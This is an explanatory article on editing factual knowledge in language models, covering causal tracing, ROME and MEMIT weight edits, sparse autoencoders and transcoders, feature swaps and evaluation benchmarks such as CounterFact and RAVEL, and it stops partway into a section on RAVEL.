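# Using interpretability features to insert or edit facts in language models

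## What is a fact inside a language model, and what does it mean to edit one?

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing a trained language model's answers about one thing while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. In training it learns many facts along with some errors, and some of the facts later go out of date. Retraining the model from scratch to correct them would take a lot of computation. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) sets out a research task that would require less: altering the model so that its answer changes only for one input and its rewordings. In the paper's example, a question-answering model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the edit had to change that answer to "Windhoek".

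Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit replaces the object. In a well-known example from the Bau Lab's project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the edit changes Paris to Rome. Researchers find false targets like this one convenient because the model is unlikely to have learned them already.

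Most editing methods change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Others leave the weights alone and change the activations, the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. They strengthen or weaken a pattern found with interpretability tools, add a new vector, or attach a lookup component that returns a stored answer when the subject appears. Comparing these approaches requires some idea of where in the computation a fact appears.

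### From prompt to answer

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer adds two things to the vector h:

new h = h + t + v

Here t is the output of the layer's attention and v is the output of its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part). Since the layers only add to h, we can picture it as a channel that runs the length of the model, which every layer reads from and writes to. This channel is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions, which is how the position of "in" gets information about the tower. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final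 token by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores to probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest probability, it is the completion.

Applying the same output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer shows which words score highest at that depth. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. "South", for South Africa, became the highest-scoring word only at layer 42.

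"Paris" is nowhere in the prompt, so the weights must supply it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for where this happens. They ran each prompt three times: once normally, once with random noise on the subject's token vectors, and once with the same noise but one internal vector reset to its value from the normal run. If resetting a vector brings the answer back, that vector carries information the answer depends on. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Resetting the residual stream at a single point, layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, resetting MLP outputs across ten neighbouring layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Resetting a single layer's MLP output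 had almost no effect.

This and later work led to a three-stage account of recall, summarised in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). Early attention gathers the subject's name into its last token, here "Tower". MLP layers at that position then add attributes of the subject to the residual stream. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the attribute that fits the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as the standard account, but adds that the contributions of several mechanisms sum to produce the answer. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), one of these mechanisms, the MLP layers, generally raises the scores of many possible answers to a relation at once.

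Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed the other layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most facts at least one other set of layers also sufficed. Benz and colleagues found that causal tracing pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location, depending on the wording. They tested only a few hand-picked cases, but their results also indicate that a fact does not sit in one layer. Editing a single layer can still work. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because an edit has to change a step that the computation must pass through, and that step need not be where the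 knowledge is.

### The MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the rows of the first matrix as keys and the rows of the second as values. For an input x, the layer takes the dot product of x with each key kⱼ, sets negative results to zero, and uses the resulting coefficients aⱼ to weight the values:

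v = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = max(0, x·kⱼ)

Each j is one neuron. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, to see whether the keys matched anything recognisable. Graduate students found at least one pattern in the passages for every key. One key matched phrases ending in a time range, and another matched passages about television shows.

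Calling an MLP layer a "memory" can mislead, because its output blends many values rather than returning one record as a database would. A typical input gave non-zero coefficients to between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from the top prediction of every value in it.

Meng and colleagues read the same layer differently. They treat the whole list of coefficients, a, as one key, and the second matrix (transposed, and written W from here on) as a map from keys to values, so that v = Wa. The weight-editing methods below use this reading.

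### Why one neuron serves many facts

The students found 3.6 patterns per key on average, and the patterns may have little to do with each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in small artificial networks. A model has more things to represent than it has dimensions. If most of them are rare, it can give each one its own direction, with the directions overlapping and interfering slightly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports evidence of this in real language models, where several neurons that each fire on many diverse inputs jointly represent a compound such as "social security".

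Changing a few neurons may not be enough to edit a fact. Knowledge Neurons, a method proposed by Dai and colleagues, picks out a handful of neurons and changes their values. When Meng and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 XL with its default settings, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit.

Interpretability researchers therefore tend to work with features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, and researchers usually represent it as a direction in activation space. Adding a vector in that direction to the activations makes the model act as if the named thing were more strongly present. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares a feature to a slider that each layer can move, and points out that weights can store facts despite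 superposition. A matrix can map the direction for Michael Jordan to the direction for basketball even if neither lines up with a neuron.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding such directions. An SAE is a separate network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features out of a large set. Each feature has a decoder vector, which the SAE scales by the feature's activity and adds to its output. The reconstruction error is the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to rebuild.

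A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describes it as a wider MLP layer with few units active at a time, and found transcoders at least as interpretable as SAEs in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. A transcoder's output is also a sum of the form Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, but it has many more terms to choose from and uses far fewer at a time, so it is closer to a lookup table than the layer it imitates is. How much this improves on the original neurons is open to dispute. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states its finding in its title.

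### Writing a fact into the weights

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced along with causal tracing, is the standard baseline for other editing methods. ROME changes the matrix W in one middle layer so that the key for the Eiffel Tower retrieves a new value.

The method begins with the key, k. It runs short texts ending in "Eiffel Tower" through the model, records the coefficients a at the last token of the name, and averages them. Next it searches for a target value, v′. Gradient descent adjusts a vector in place of the MLP layer's output at that token until the model gives "Rome" a high probability. A second term in the search holds the predictions for "Eiffel Tower is a" near their original values, so that the thing in Rome is still a tower. The last step is to find the matrix W′ that satisfies W′k = v′ exactly and disturbs other stored keys as little as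 possible. This has a closed solution:

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. The added part is one column times one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts at once. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers (3 to 8 in the model GPT-J) and finds the best overall fit, whereas ROME requires an exact match. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection that removes the part of the weight change that would act on a large sample of keys worth preserving, so their values stay the same or nearly the same. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues,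 2026) shows that all three methods solve the same problem but balance new facts against old ones differently. In that paper's tests, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 successive edits.

### A weight change is also an activation change

Weight edits and activation edits look like different kinds of intervention, but one line of algebra connects them. Before an edit the layer writes Wa into the residual stream. Afterwards it writes (W + ΔW)a. For the same input, the edit has therefore added

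Δh = ΔW a

to the residual stream at that position. Putting ROME's formula in for ΔW gives

Δh = s(v′ − Wk), where s = kᵀC⁻¹a / kᵀC⁻¹k

So a ROME edit always pushes along one fixed direction, v′ − Wk, and only the strength s depends on the input. At the Eiffel Tower's own key, s is 1. For a subject with a similar key, such as the Louvre, s can be well above zero, and then the model also becomes more likely to place the Louvre in Rome. The coefficient s acts as a gate, the rule that determines whether an edit applies to the current input, but it varies continuously and nobody set a threshold for it.

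MEMIT first finds a vector that conveys the new fact when added to the residual stream, then computes weight changes that reproduce that addition.

Some activation edits can also be written as weight edits. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) compares forms of activation steering, which shifts a model's behaviour with a vector at run time. Removing a direction d of unit length turns h into h − d(dᵀh). Because this operation is linear, one can build it into the weights by replacing W with W − ddᵀW in every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Amplifying a direction works similarly, but it cannot produce a feature that was absent. Adding a constant vector can, but it adds the same vector whatever the prompt is about. Editing a fact this way therefore requires a gate that restricts the vector to relevant prompts, since a vector that promotes "Rome" would otherwise also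 promote it in prompts about the Louvre.

Matching at one layer does not make weight edits and activation edits interchangeable across a whole model. A change in one layer alters the input to all later ones, and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) concludes that full equivalence requires modifying the activations throughout the model. Still, the two kinds of edit can both be described as vectors added to the residual stream. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses this to convert steering vectors into edits of individual weight components.

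### Scoring an edit

Three scores recur in nearly every paper on editing. Suppose the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

Edit success (also called reliability, efficacy or accuracy) is how often the model gives the new object on the prompt used for the edit. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" should now yield "Rome". Paraphrase success, or generalisation, is how often the model gives the new object when that prompt is reworded, such as "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". Locality, or specificity, is how well the edit preserves the model's answers to other prompts. For example, "The Louvre is located in" should still yield "Paris".

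An editing method can do well on one score by doing worse on another, as these percentages from Meng and colleagues for single edits to GPT-2 XL show.

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

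Plain finetuning teaches the model the new fact but damages neighbouring facts. Limiting how much the weights can change mostly preserves them, but the new fact often fails to carry over to other wordings. The baseline for ROME's locality score is the unedited model's 78.1%, not 100%.

These figures come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for this purpose. It has 21,919 records, each pairing a true triple with a false object for the model to adopt. The locality prompts cover other subjects that share the original object, such as the Louvre, which is also in Paris, because an edit is most likely to change facts about those subjects by mistake. The scoring is lenient in that an edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model's most probable completion is something else.

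ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), an older question-answering dataset, is stricter on this point because it requires the new object to be the top answer. Its weakness is its locality test, which uses one randomly chosen unrelated fact per record. GPT-2 XL scores 24.2% on that test both before and after a ROME edit. Meng and colleagues warn that the measure is not sensitive to damage, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that an edit did no harm.

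Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024), in *WikiFactDiff*, argue that the updates in both datasets are random and unrealistic. If an update changes Einstein's field to biology, for example, it is unclear what should happen to E = mc². Their own dataset compares snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from January 2021 and February 2023, and labels triples as new, obsolete or unchanged. Only 32,875 of its 327,688 updates replace one object with another, which is the only kind of change in CounterFact. Another 155,105 add a relation to an existing subject, and 132,857 introduce a new subject. Ammar Khodja and colleagues could run existing editing methods only on replacements (a subset of 10,412), because the other kinds of update would have needed new algorithms.

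## How does inserting a fact differ from sparse autoencoder reconstruction?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to copy a model's activations, and a good copy leaves the model's answers unchanged. Inserting a fact, by contrast, succeeds when it changes the model's answer. The SAE's features may still be useful for editing, but its training does not select them for that purpose.

### The two objectives

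Write zⱼ for the coefficient of feature j (zero for most features), dⱼ for its decoder vector and b for a constant vector. The SAE's copy of an activation vector h is then

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss, which in this notation is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. The second is the total size of the coefficients, times a number λ that the researcher chooses. An SAE has more features than h has dimensions, so without the second term it could reconstruct h well without separating it into meaningful parts. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Many recent SAEs instead use the TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

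If the reconstruction error were zero, replacing h with ĥ would not change the model's behavior. This loss does not include the model's answers.

In an edit, the answer is the target. Suppose we want a vector v that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when we add it to h. We would minimise

L(v) = −log P(Rome | "The Eiffel Tower is located in", with h + v in place of h)

This loss is 4.6 if the model gives "Rome" a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if it gives 90%. Leaving the activation alone (v = 0) gives a low loss only if the model already places the tower in Rome. ROME minimises a loss of this kind when it searches for its target value. ROME does not depend on the transformer's design, since any matrix can serve as a map from keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

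The two kinds of training also use different data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) trained each of its SAEs on five million activations from ordinary text, whereas an edit uses a few prompts about one subject. An SAE may learn features for Paris, Rome and towers from ordinary text, but it is unlikely to learn one for the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. To insert that fact, an editor has to combine existing features, add something new, or alter the SAE, as the MicroEdit method does by retraining the decoder.

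A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more frequent than others, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best (TopK) recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the frequent ones, which is discouraging for facts because any particular subject is rare in ordinary text. In real models, SAEs whose decoder vectors had to stay close to random starting values did about as well as fully trained ones on RAVEL, which tests changing one attribute of a subject while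 preserving the others.

### Why a transcoder is closer to a stored fact

A transcoder can have the same parts as an SAE. As Dunefsky explains, only the training objective differs:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the input to an MLP layer, MLP(x) is the layer's actual output and TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction of it.

An SAE trained on the output of the layer that looks up "Paris" for "Eiffel Tower" receives a vector that already contains Paris, so its Paris feature detects Paris and writes it back. A transcoder receives the vector from before the lookup, so one of its features could detect the tower and write Paris, as a stored fact does. The feature's encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, would be the key, and its decoder vector would be the value. Replacing that decoder vector with one for Rome would then edit the fact, provided that the feature responded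 to the tower and to little else.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether an SAE or a transcoder comes closer to a layer's real keys and values. They trained a five-layer language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once, which gave them a known key and value for every neuron. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features, and used cosine similarity to find each tool's closest match to every true value vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The matches averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

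The SAE had enough capacity to do better, since its design allowed a decoder identical to the true values. Its task was also easier, because its input was the vector it had to produce. It probably fell short because there are more ways to copy an output than to reproduce the computation behind it. However, the training text consisted of short children's stories, and the model was too small to represent world knowledge, so the experiment did not cover facts.

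Results from larger models are less favourable to transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features closely match a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these features made up around half of all feature activity. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP layer's own computation well. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron-like features' share of activity was near zero in the early layers and passed 50% only around the middle of the model. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL linked factual recall to layer 15 of 48. If factual recall occurs at a similar depth in Gemma, it may begin in layers where transcoder features correspond least to the original MLP.

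Transcoders also have two practical drawbacks. First, *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, reports that transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on MLP outputs did at the same sparsity. Second, a transcoder covers one component, usually an MLP layer, while an SAE can work on the residual stream directly. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) calls this the only disadvantage of transcoders. It matters for editing because Hochman and colleagues found that most facts need several layers, so a transcoder for one layer may capture only part of how the model recalls a fact.

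### One form for all insertions

Whichever tool supplies the vector, we can write an insertion into the residual stream as

h′ = h + g(h)v

where v is the vector to insert and g(h) is the gate, a number that depends on the current activation. If g is constant, every prompt gets the same push and v is a steering direction. If g is 1 when h matches a stored key and 0 otherwise, the key and v together form an entry in a lookup table. ROME falls between these cases, because its coefficient s grows with the similarity between the current key and the tower's. Setting an SAE feature to a chosen strength c also fits the form, with the decoder vector dⱼ as v and c − zⱼ as the gate.

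As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose activations have two dimensions, with "Paris" as the direction (1, 0) and "Rome" as (0, 1). At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", h is (4, 0.5), with a strong Paris component and a weak Rome one. An SAE with one feature for each city reconstructs this as (3.8, 0.4), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.1). To edit the tower's represented location to Rome, we swap the two coefficients and get (0.4, 3.8). Adding the error back gives (0.6, 3.9), so Rome is now stronger.

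In the general form, v is (−1, 1), the Rome direction minus the Paris direction, and the gate is the difference between the coefficients, 3.8 − 0.4 = 3.4:

(4, 0.5) + 3.4 × (−1, 1) = (0.6, 3.9)

For the Louvre, h = (3.6, 0.3), which the SAE reconstructs as (3.5, 0.2). The gate is 3.3 and the result is (0.3, 3.6), so the edit places the Louvre in Rome too. The same would happen to the capital of France, or to anything else that activates the Paris feature. The feature represents Paris, but we wanted to change only the tower's location. The gate depends only on how strongly each city is present, not on which subject activated the Paris feature.

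To avoid this, we need a key for the tower. Suppose activations have a third dimension for the Eiffel Tower itself, with a value of 5 for the tower and 0.4 for the Louvre, another Paris landmark. Let the key be k = (0, 0, 1) and the inserted vector be v = (−3.4, 3.4, 0). The table compares four gates.

| Edit | Eiffel Tower | Louvre |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 0.5, 5) | (3.6, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Swap of SAE coefficients | (0.6, 3.9, 5) | (0.3, 3.6, 0.4) |
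| Steering: g = 1 for every prompt | (0.6, 3.9, 5) | (0.2, 3.7, 0.4) |
| Lookup: g = 1 only if k·h > 3 | (0.6, 3.9, 5) | (3.6, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Graded gate: g = k·h / 5 | (0.6, 3.9, 5) | (3.33, 0.57, 0.4) |

All four edits have the same effect on the tower, so edit success cannot distinguish them. They differ only in their effect on the Louvre, which tests locality. The graded gate resembles ROME's and shifts the output for the Louvre slightly towards Rome, though not enough to change the answer here.

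Even a key that detects the Eiffel Tower perfectly doesn't identify which relation the prompt is about. The gate would also be 1 for "The Eiffel Tower is made of", where a push towards Rome is irrelevant. Whether the push does harm there depends on what later layers extract from the activation.

### Dropping the reconstruction error or adding it back

After changing the coefficients from z to z′, an editor can put the new reconstruction ĥ′ into the model as it stands, or add the old error to it first. Adding the error back gives

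h′ = ĥ′ + (h − ĥ) = h + Σⱼ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ

The original activation stays in place and only the difference between the coefficients z and z′ affects the model, so if they are equal, the model runs exactly as before. Recent work often takes this approach. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses it for transcoders, adding the difference to the MLP layer's output, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) keeps the reconstruction error in all its interventions.

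Dropping the error makes little difference in the toy example, where the result is (0.4, 3.8) instead of (0.6, 3.9). In a real model, it can do considerable damage before anyone edits a fact. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with a transcoder, which raised the model's loss to that of an earlier version trained on only 25% of the data. Passing the residual stream through one SAE raised the loss further, to that of a version trained on roughly 10% of the data.

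Delisle and Tan made the same kind of replacement with an SAE in the middle layer of nine models, ranging from 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The loss rose by between 0.08 and 0.24 nats per token. An increase of 0.24 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token about 21% less probability. The increase applies to every prompt, including those unrelated to the edit.

Adding the error back has a different drawback, because the error may contain part of the old fact. Suppose a less accurate SAE reconstructed the tower's activation as (2.5, 0.4), leaving an error of (1.5, 0.1). Swapping the coefficients and adding the error back would give (1.9, 2.6), with Rome only slightly ahead. Dropping the error would give (0.4, 2.5), which changes the city more clearly but also loses everything else in the error.

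An editor also has to choose which features to change, often with only a short description of each. Paulo and Belrose tested how much such descriptions capture by having a language model write a one-sentence description of each of the transcoder's 32,768 features. A language model then used the descriptions to predict how active each feature should be on a given text, and the transcoder's decoder turned these predictions into an output. The loss rose about as much as it did when they set the layer's output to zero.

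False positives were the main cause. Only 32 features are active at a time, so a predictor that correctly classified 99% of the inactive ones would still switch on more than 300 by mistake. The predictions correctly classified only 80% of them on average. A label such as "Paris" is therefore a poor guide to which other prompts an edit to that feature will affect.

### When one direction dominates the activations

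An SAE can have a low overall error but a large error in the part of the activation that matters for an edit. In the middle layers of many models, a few activation values are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan found that these "massive activations" cause between 70% and 99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction. An SAE can therefore score very well by reconstructing that direction, even if it reconstructs the rest less accurately. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

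The dominant direction also distorts the choice of features. Researchers often rank features by how much the model's loss rises when they remove each one. In the affected models, most of the top-ranked features jointly rebuilt the dominant direction, and these features differed between training runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in a second SAE trained on the same data.

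Delisle and Tan then tested whether this matters for editing, using a point of grammar. They took sentences that should continue with "is" or "are" and tried to flip the verb. For each sentence they wrote a donor, in which the subject changed from singular to plural or the reverse. They copied the coefficients of five features, chosen from the 50 highest-ranked, from the donor into the original:

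h′ = h + λ Σⱼ [zⱼ(donor) − zⱼ(h)]dⱼ

Here λ is the strength of the edit, and λ = 1 gives an exact copy. The edit left the reconstruction error in place. To count as a success, the model had to both switch to the other verb after the edit and keep the original verb when the coefficients came from a control sentence, in which only a different noun had changed.

They compared the standard ranking with two corrections. The first kept the same SAE but excluded features aligned with the dominant direction. The second used a new SAE trained on activations with that direction removed. The table gives the success rates in percent.

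| Model | Standard ranking | Same SAE, aligned features excluded | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

The corrections made a large difference in Pythia-1.4B and a small one in GPT-2 and Qwen. Gemma-2-2B did not need them, and its dominant direction holds a smaller share of the variance (78%). Doubling the edit strength raised the success rate with the corrected rankings to about 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 49% in GPT-2, but the rate with the standard ranking stayed at zero in both. In Pythia-1.4B, using one feature worked nearly as well as using five. The original SAE therefore already contained a usable feature, but it fell outside the top 50 in the standard ranking.

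This experiment tested grammar, and success rates could well be lower for facts about individual subjects, which come up less often in ordinary text than the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data mostly found frequent features.

### Filtering weight changes through SAE features

Weight edits also add vectors to the residual stream, so one could try to refine an edit by keeping only the part that lies along relevant SAE features. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tried this on the mathematical skill of Gemma-3-4B-IT. They finetuned the model on 3,865 number theory problems, then projected the change in weights onto the decoder vectors of features that were more active on number theory than on other subjects.

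The projection kept only about 2.1% of the change's norm (its overall size) with SAEs of 16,384 features per layer, and about 3.5% with 262,144. Neither version produced a significant gain in any of the seven areas of mathematics tested.

SAEs were more useful for deciding where to apply the change. Lei and colleagues used them to find the 14 of 34 layers with the features most specific to number theory, and added the unfiltered weight change only to those layers. Accuracy on number theory rose from 29.6% to 39.4%, compared with 30.0% when they added the same change to all 34 layers. Accuracy also improved significantly in four other areas with the 14-layer change.

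The comparison does not establish exactly why projection failed. The best projected version scaled the change by 0.70 and the best unfiltered one by 0.80, so the projected change had a different direction and was also many times smaller. Lei and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between SAE features, which describe activations, and weight changes, which describe computations.

Because of this mismatch, the projection could remove an edit that inserts a fact. In the paper's formula for the projection, each feature contributes through dᵀΔWd, which measures how strongly the weight change ΔW maps the feature's direction d onto itself. Suppose an edit maps the tower's direction t to the Rome direction r, so that ΔW = rtᵀ. If t and r are at right angles, both tᵀΔWt and rᵀΔWr are zero, so the projection would remove the whole edit, even if the SAE had a perfect feature for the tower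 and another for Rome.

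## Can a fact be changed by adjusting features the model already has?

Researchers can make a model give a different answer by adjusting its existing features while it processes a prompt. They don't change the weights, so the model goes back to its old answer when they stop. The new answer usually comes from another fact the model has already learned.

In the notation of the previous section, the editor replaces a feature's coefficient zⱼ with a new value z′ⱼ, which adds (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ to the activation. There are three common ways to choose the new value:

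- Switching a feature off (ablation) sets z′ⱼ to zero. For a stronger effect, some researchers use a negative value.
- Amplifying a feature sets z′ⱼ higher than the prompt itself would.
- Copying a feature sets z′ⱼ to the value it takes on a different prompt. Papers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching.

A swap combines these operations. The editor switches off the features for one thing and amplifies or copies in the features for another.

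### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried swapping one concept for another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. If it goes through Texas, replacing Texas with California partway through should produce the capital of California.

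Lindsey and colleagues found the features by training a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to the outputs of several MLP layers. For each prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to a group that promotes "Austin". They conclude that the model reasons in two steps here, although it also uses a shortcut.

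The graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates the model, so the researchers checked the graph by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model's completion was not a capital.

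The swap itself went as follows:

1. Run the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and note which features represent California.
2. Run the Dallas prompt again, holding the Texas features at a negative multiple of their usual activity.
3. In the same run, activate the California features from step 1.
4. Let the model finish the computation.

When the editor supplied California, the model itself produced the capital and answered "Sacramento". Supplying other places also worked, but the features for some places that were not US states had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism that the prompt had set up.

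This example is one of the method's successes. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How often swaps succeed

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates on a larger set of swaps in Gemma 2 2B, covering ten countries and three relations (capital, currency and main language). The method, which needs no graph of influences, takes the five most active SAE features at each token in every layer and links two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt has a correlation above 0.9. It discards any feature that is active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens. The remaining features form about 70 connected groups per prompt, and only two or three of these groups strongly affect the answer. Those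 groups usually correspond to the country or the relation in the question.

Switching off a group of features shows what it contributes. For a prompt about China's capital, the unmodified model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China group off, the top answers were "Madrid" (39%) and "Warsaw" (10%), which are still capitals but of the wrong countries. With the capital group off, the top answer was "the", at only 12%. Switching off the currency group had a smaller effect, lowering the probability of "Yuan" from 80% to 59%.

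Deng and colleagues then switched off the groups for what the prompt asked about and amplified the groups for something else. They used a question format they had not used to find the groups.

| Swap | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Country | China's capital → Nigeria's capital | 96% |
| Relation | China's capital → China's currency | 92% |
| Both | China's capital → Nigeria's currency | 90% |

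Success rates varied widely between facts. When an edit changed both the country and the relation, every swap to a capital succeeded, but swaps to Russia's currency succeeded on only 2 of 18 prompts, and swaps to Poland's currency and China's language each succeeded on half. The group for Russia worked on every prompt for its capital and its language, so a group that works for some facts about a country may still fail for others. These rates are probably higher than they would be for obscure subjects, because countries and their capitals are among the best-known facts in any training set.

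### What a swap cannot do

A language model produces one token per forward pass, and an intervention affects only the passes in which software alters the activations. For an answer several tokens long, the software usually has to repeat the change at each pass. If the next prompt about Dallas is run without the intervention, the model would output "Austin" again.

Leaving the swap on permanently would affect every prompt that activates the Texas features, so a question about the largest city in Texas might get the answer "Los Angeles". Swapping Paris for Rome in the toy example causes the same problem.

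A swap also needs a donor, another subject for which the desired answer is already true. California is a donor for "Sacramento", but no state has Houston as its capital, so a swap can't make Houston the capital of Texas. An editor could instead activate features that promote the word "Houston" near the end of the computation. That would produce the desired word without connecting it to Texas or to capitals, so the edit would also need a gate that detects both. Existing features might help build that gate, but the association would be new.

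### Can the country change while the continent stays?

Even when a donor exists, copying its features may change more than the editor wants. The country swap in Gemma changed China's capital, currency and language together, whereas an edit to one fact should change only one of them.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark to measure this kind of precision. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

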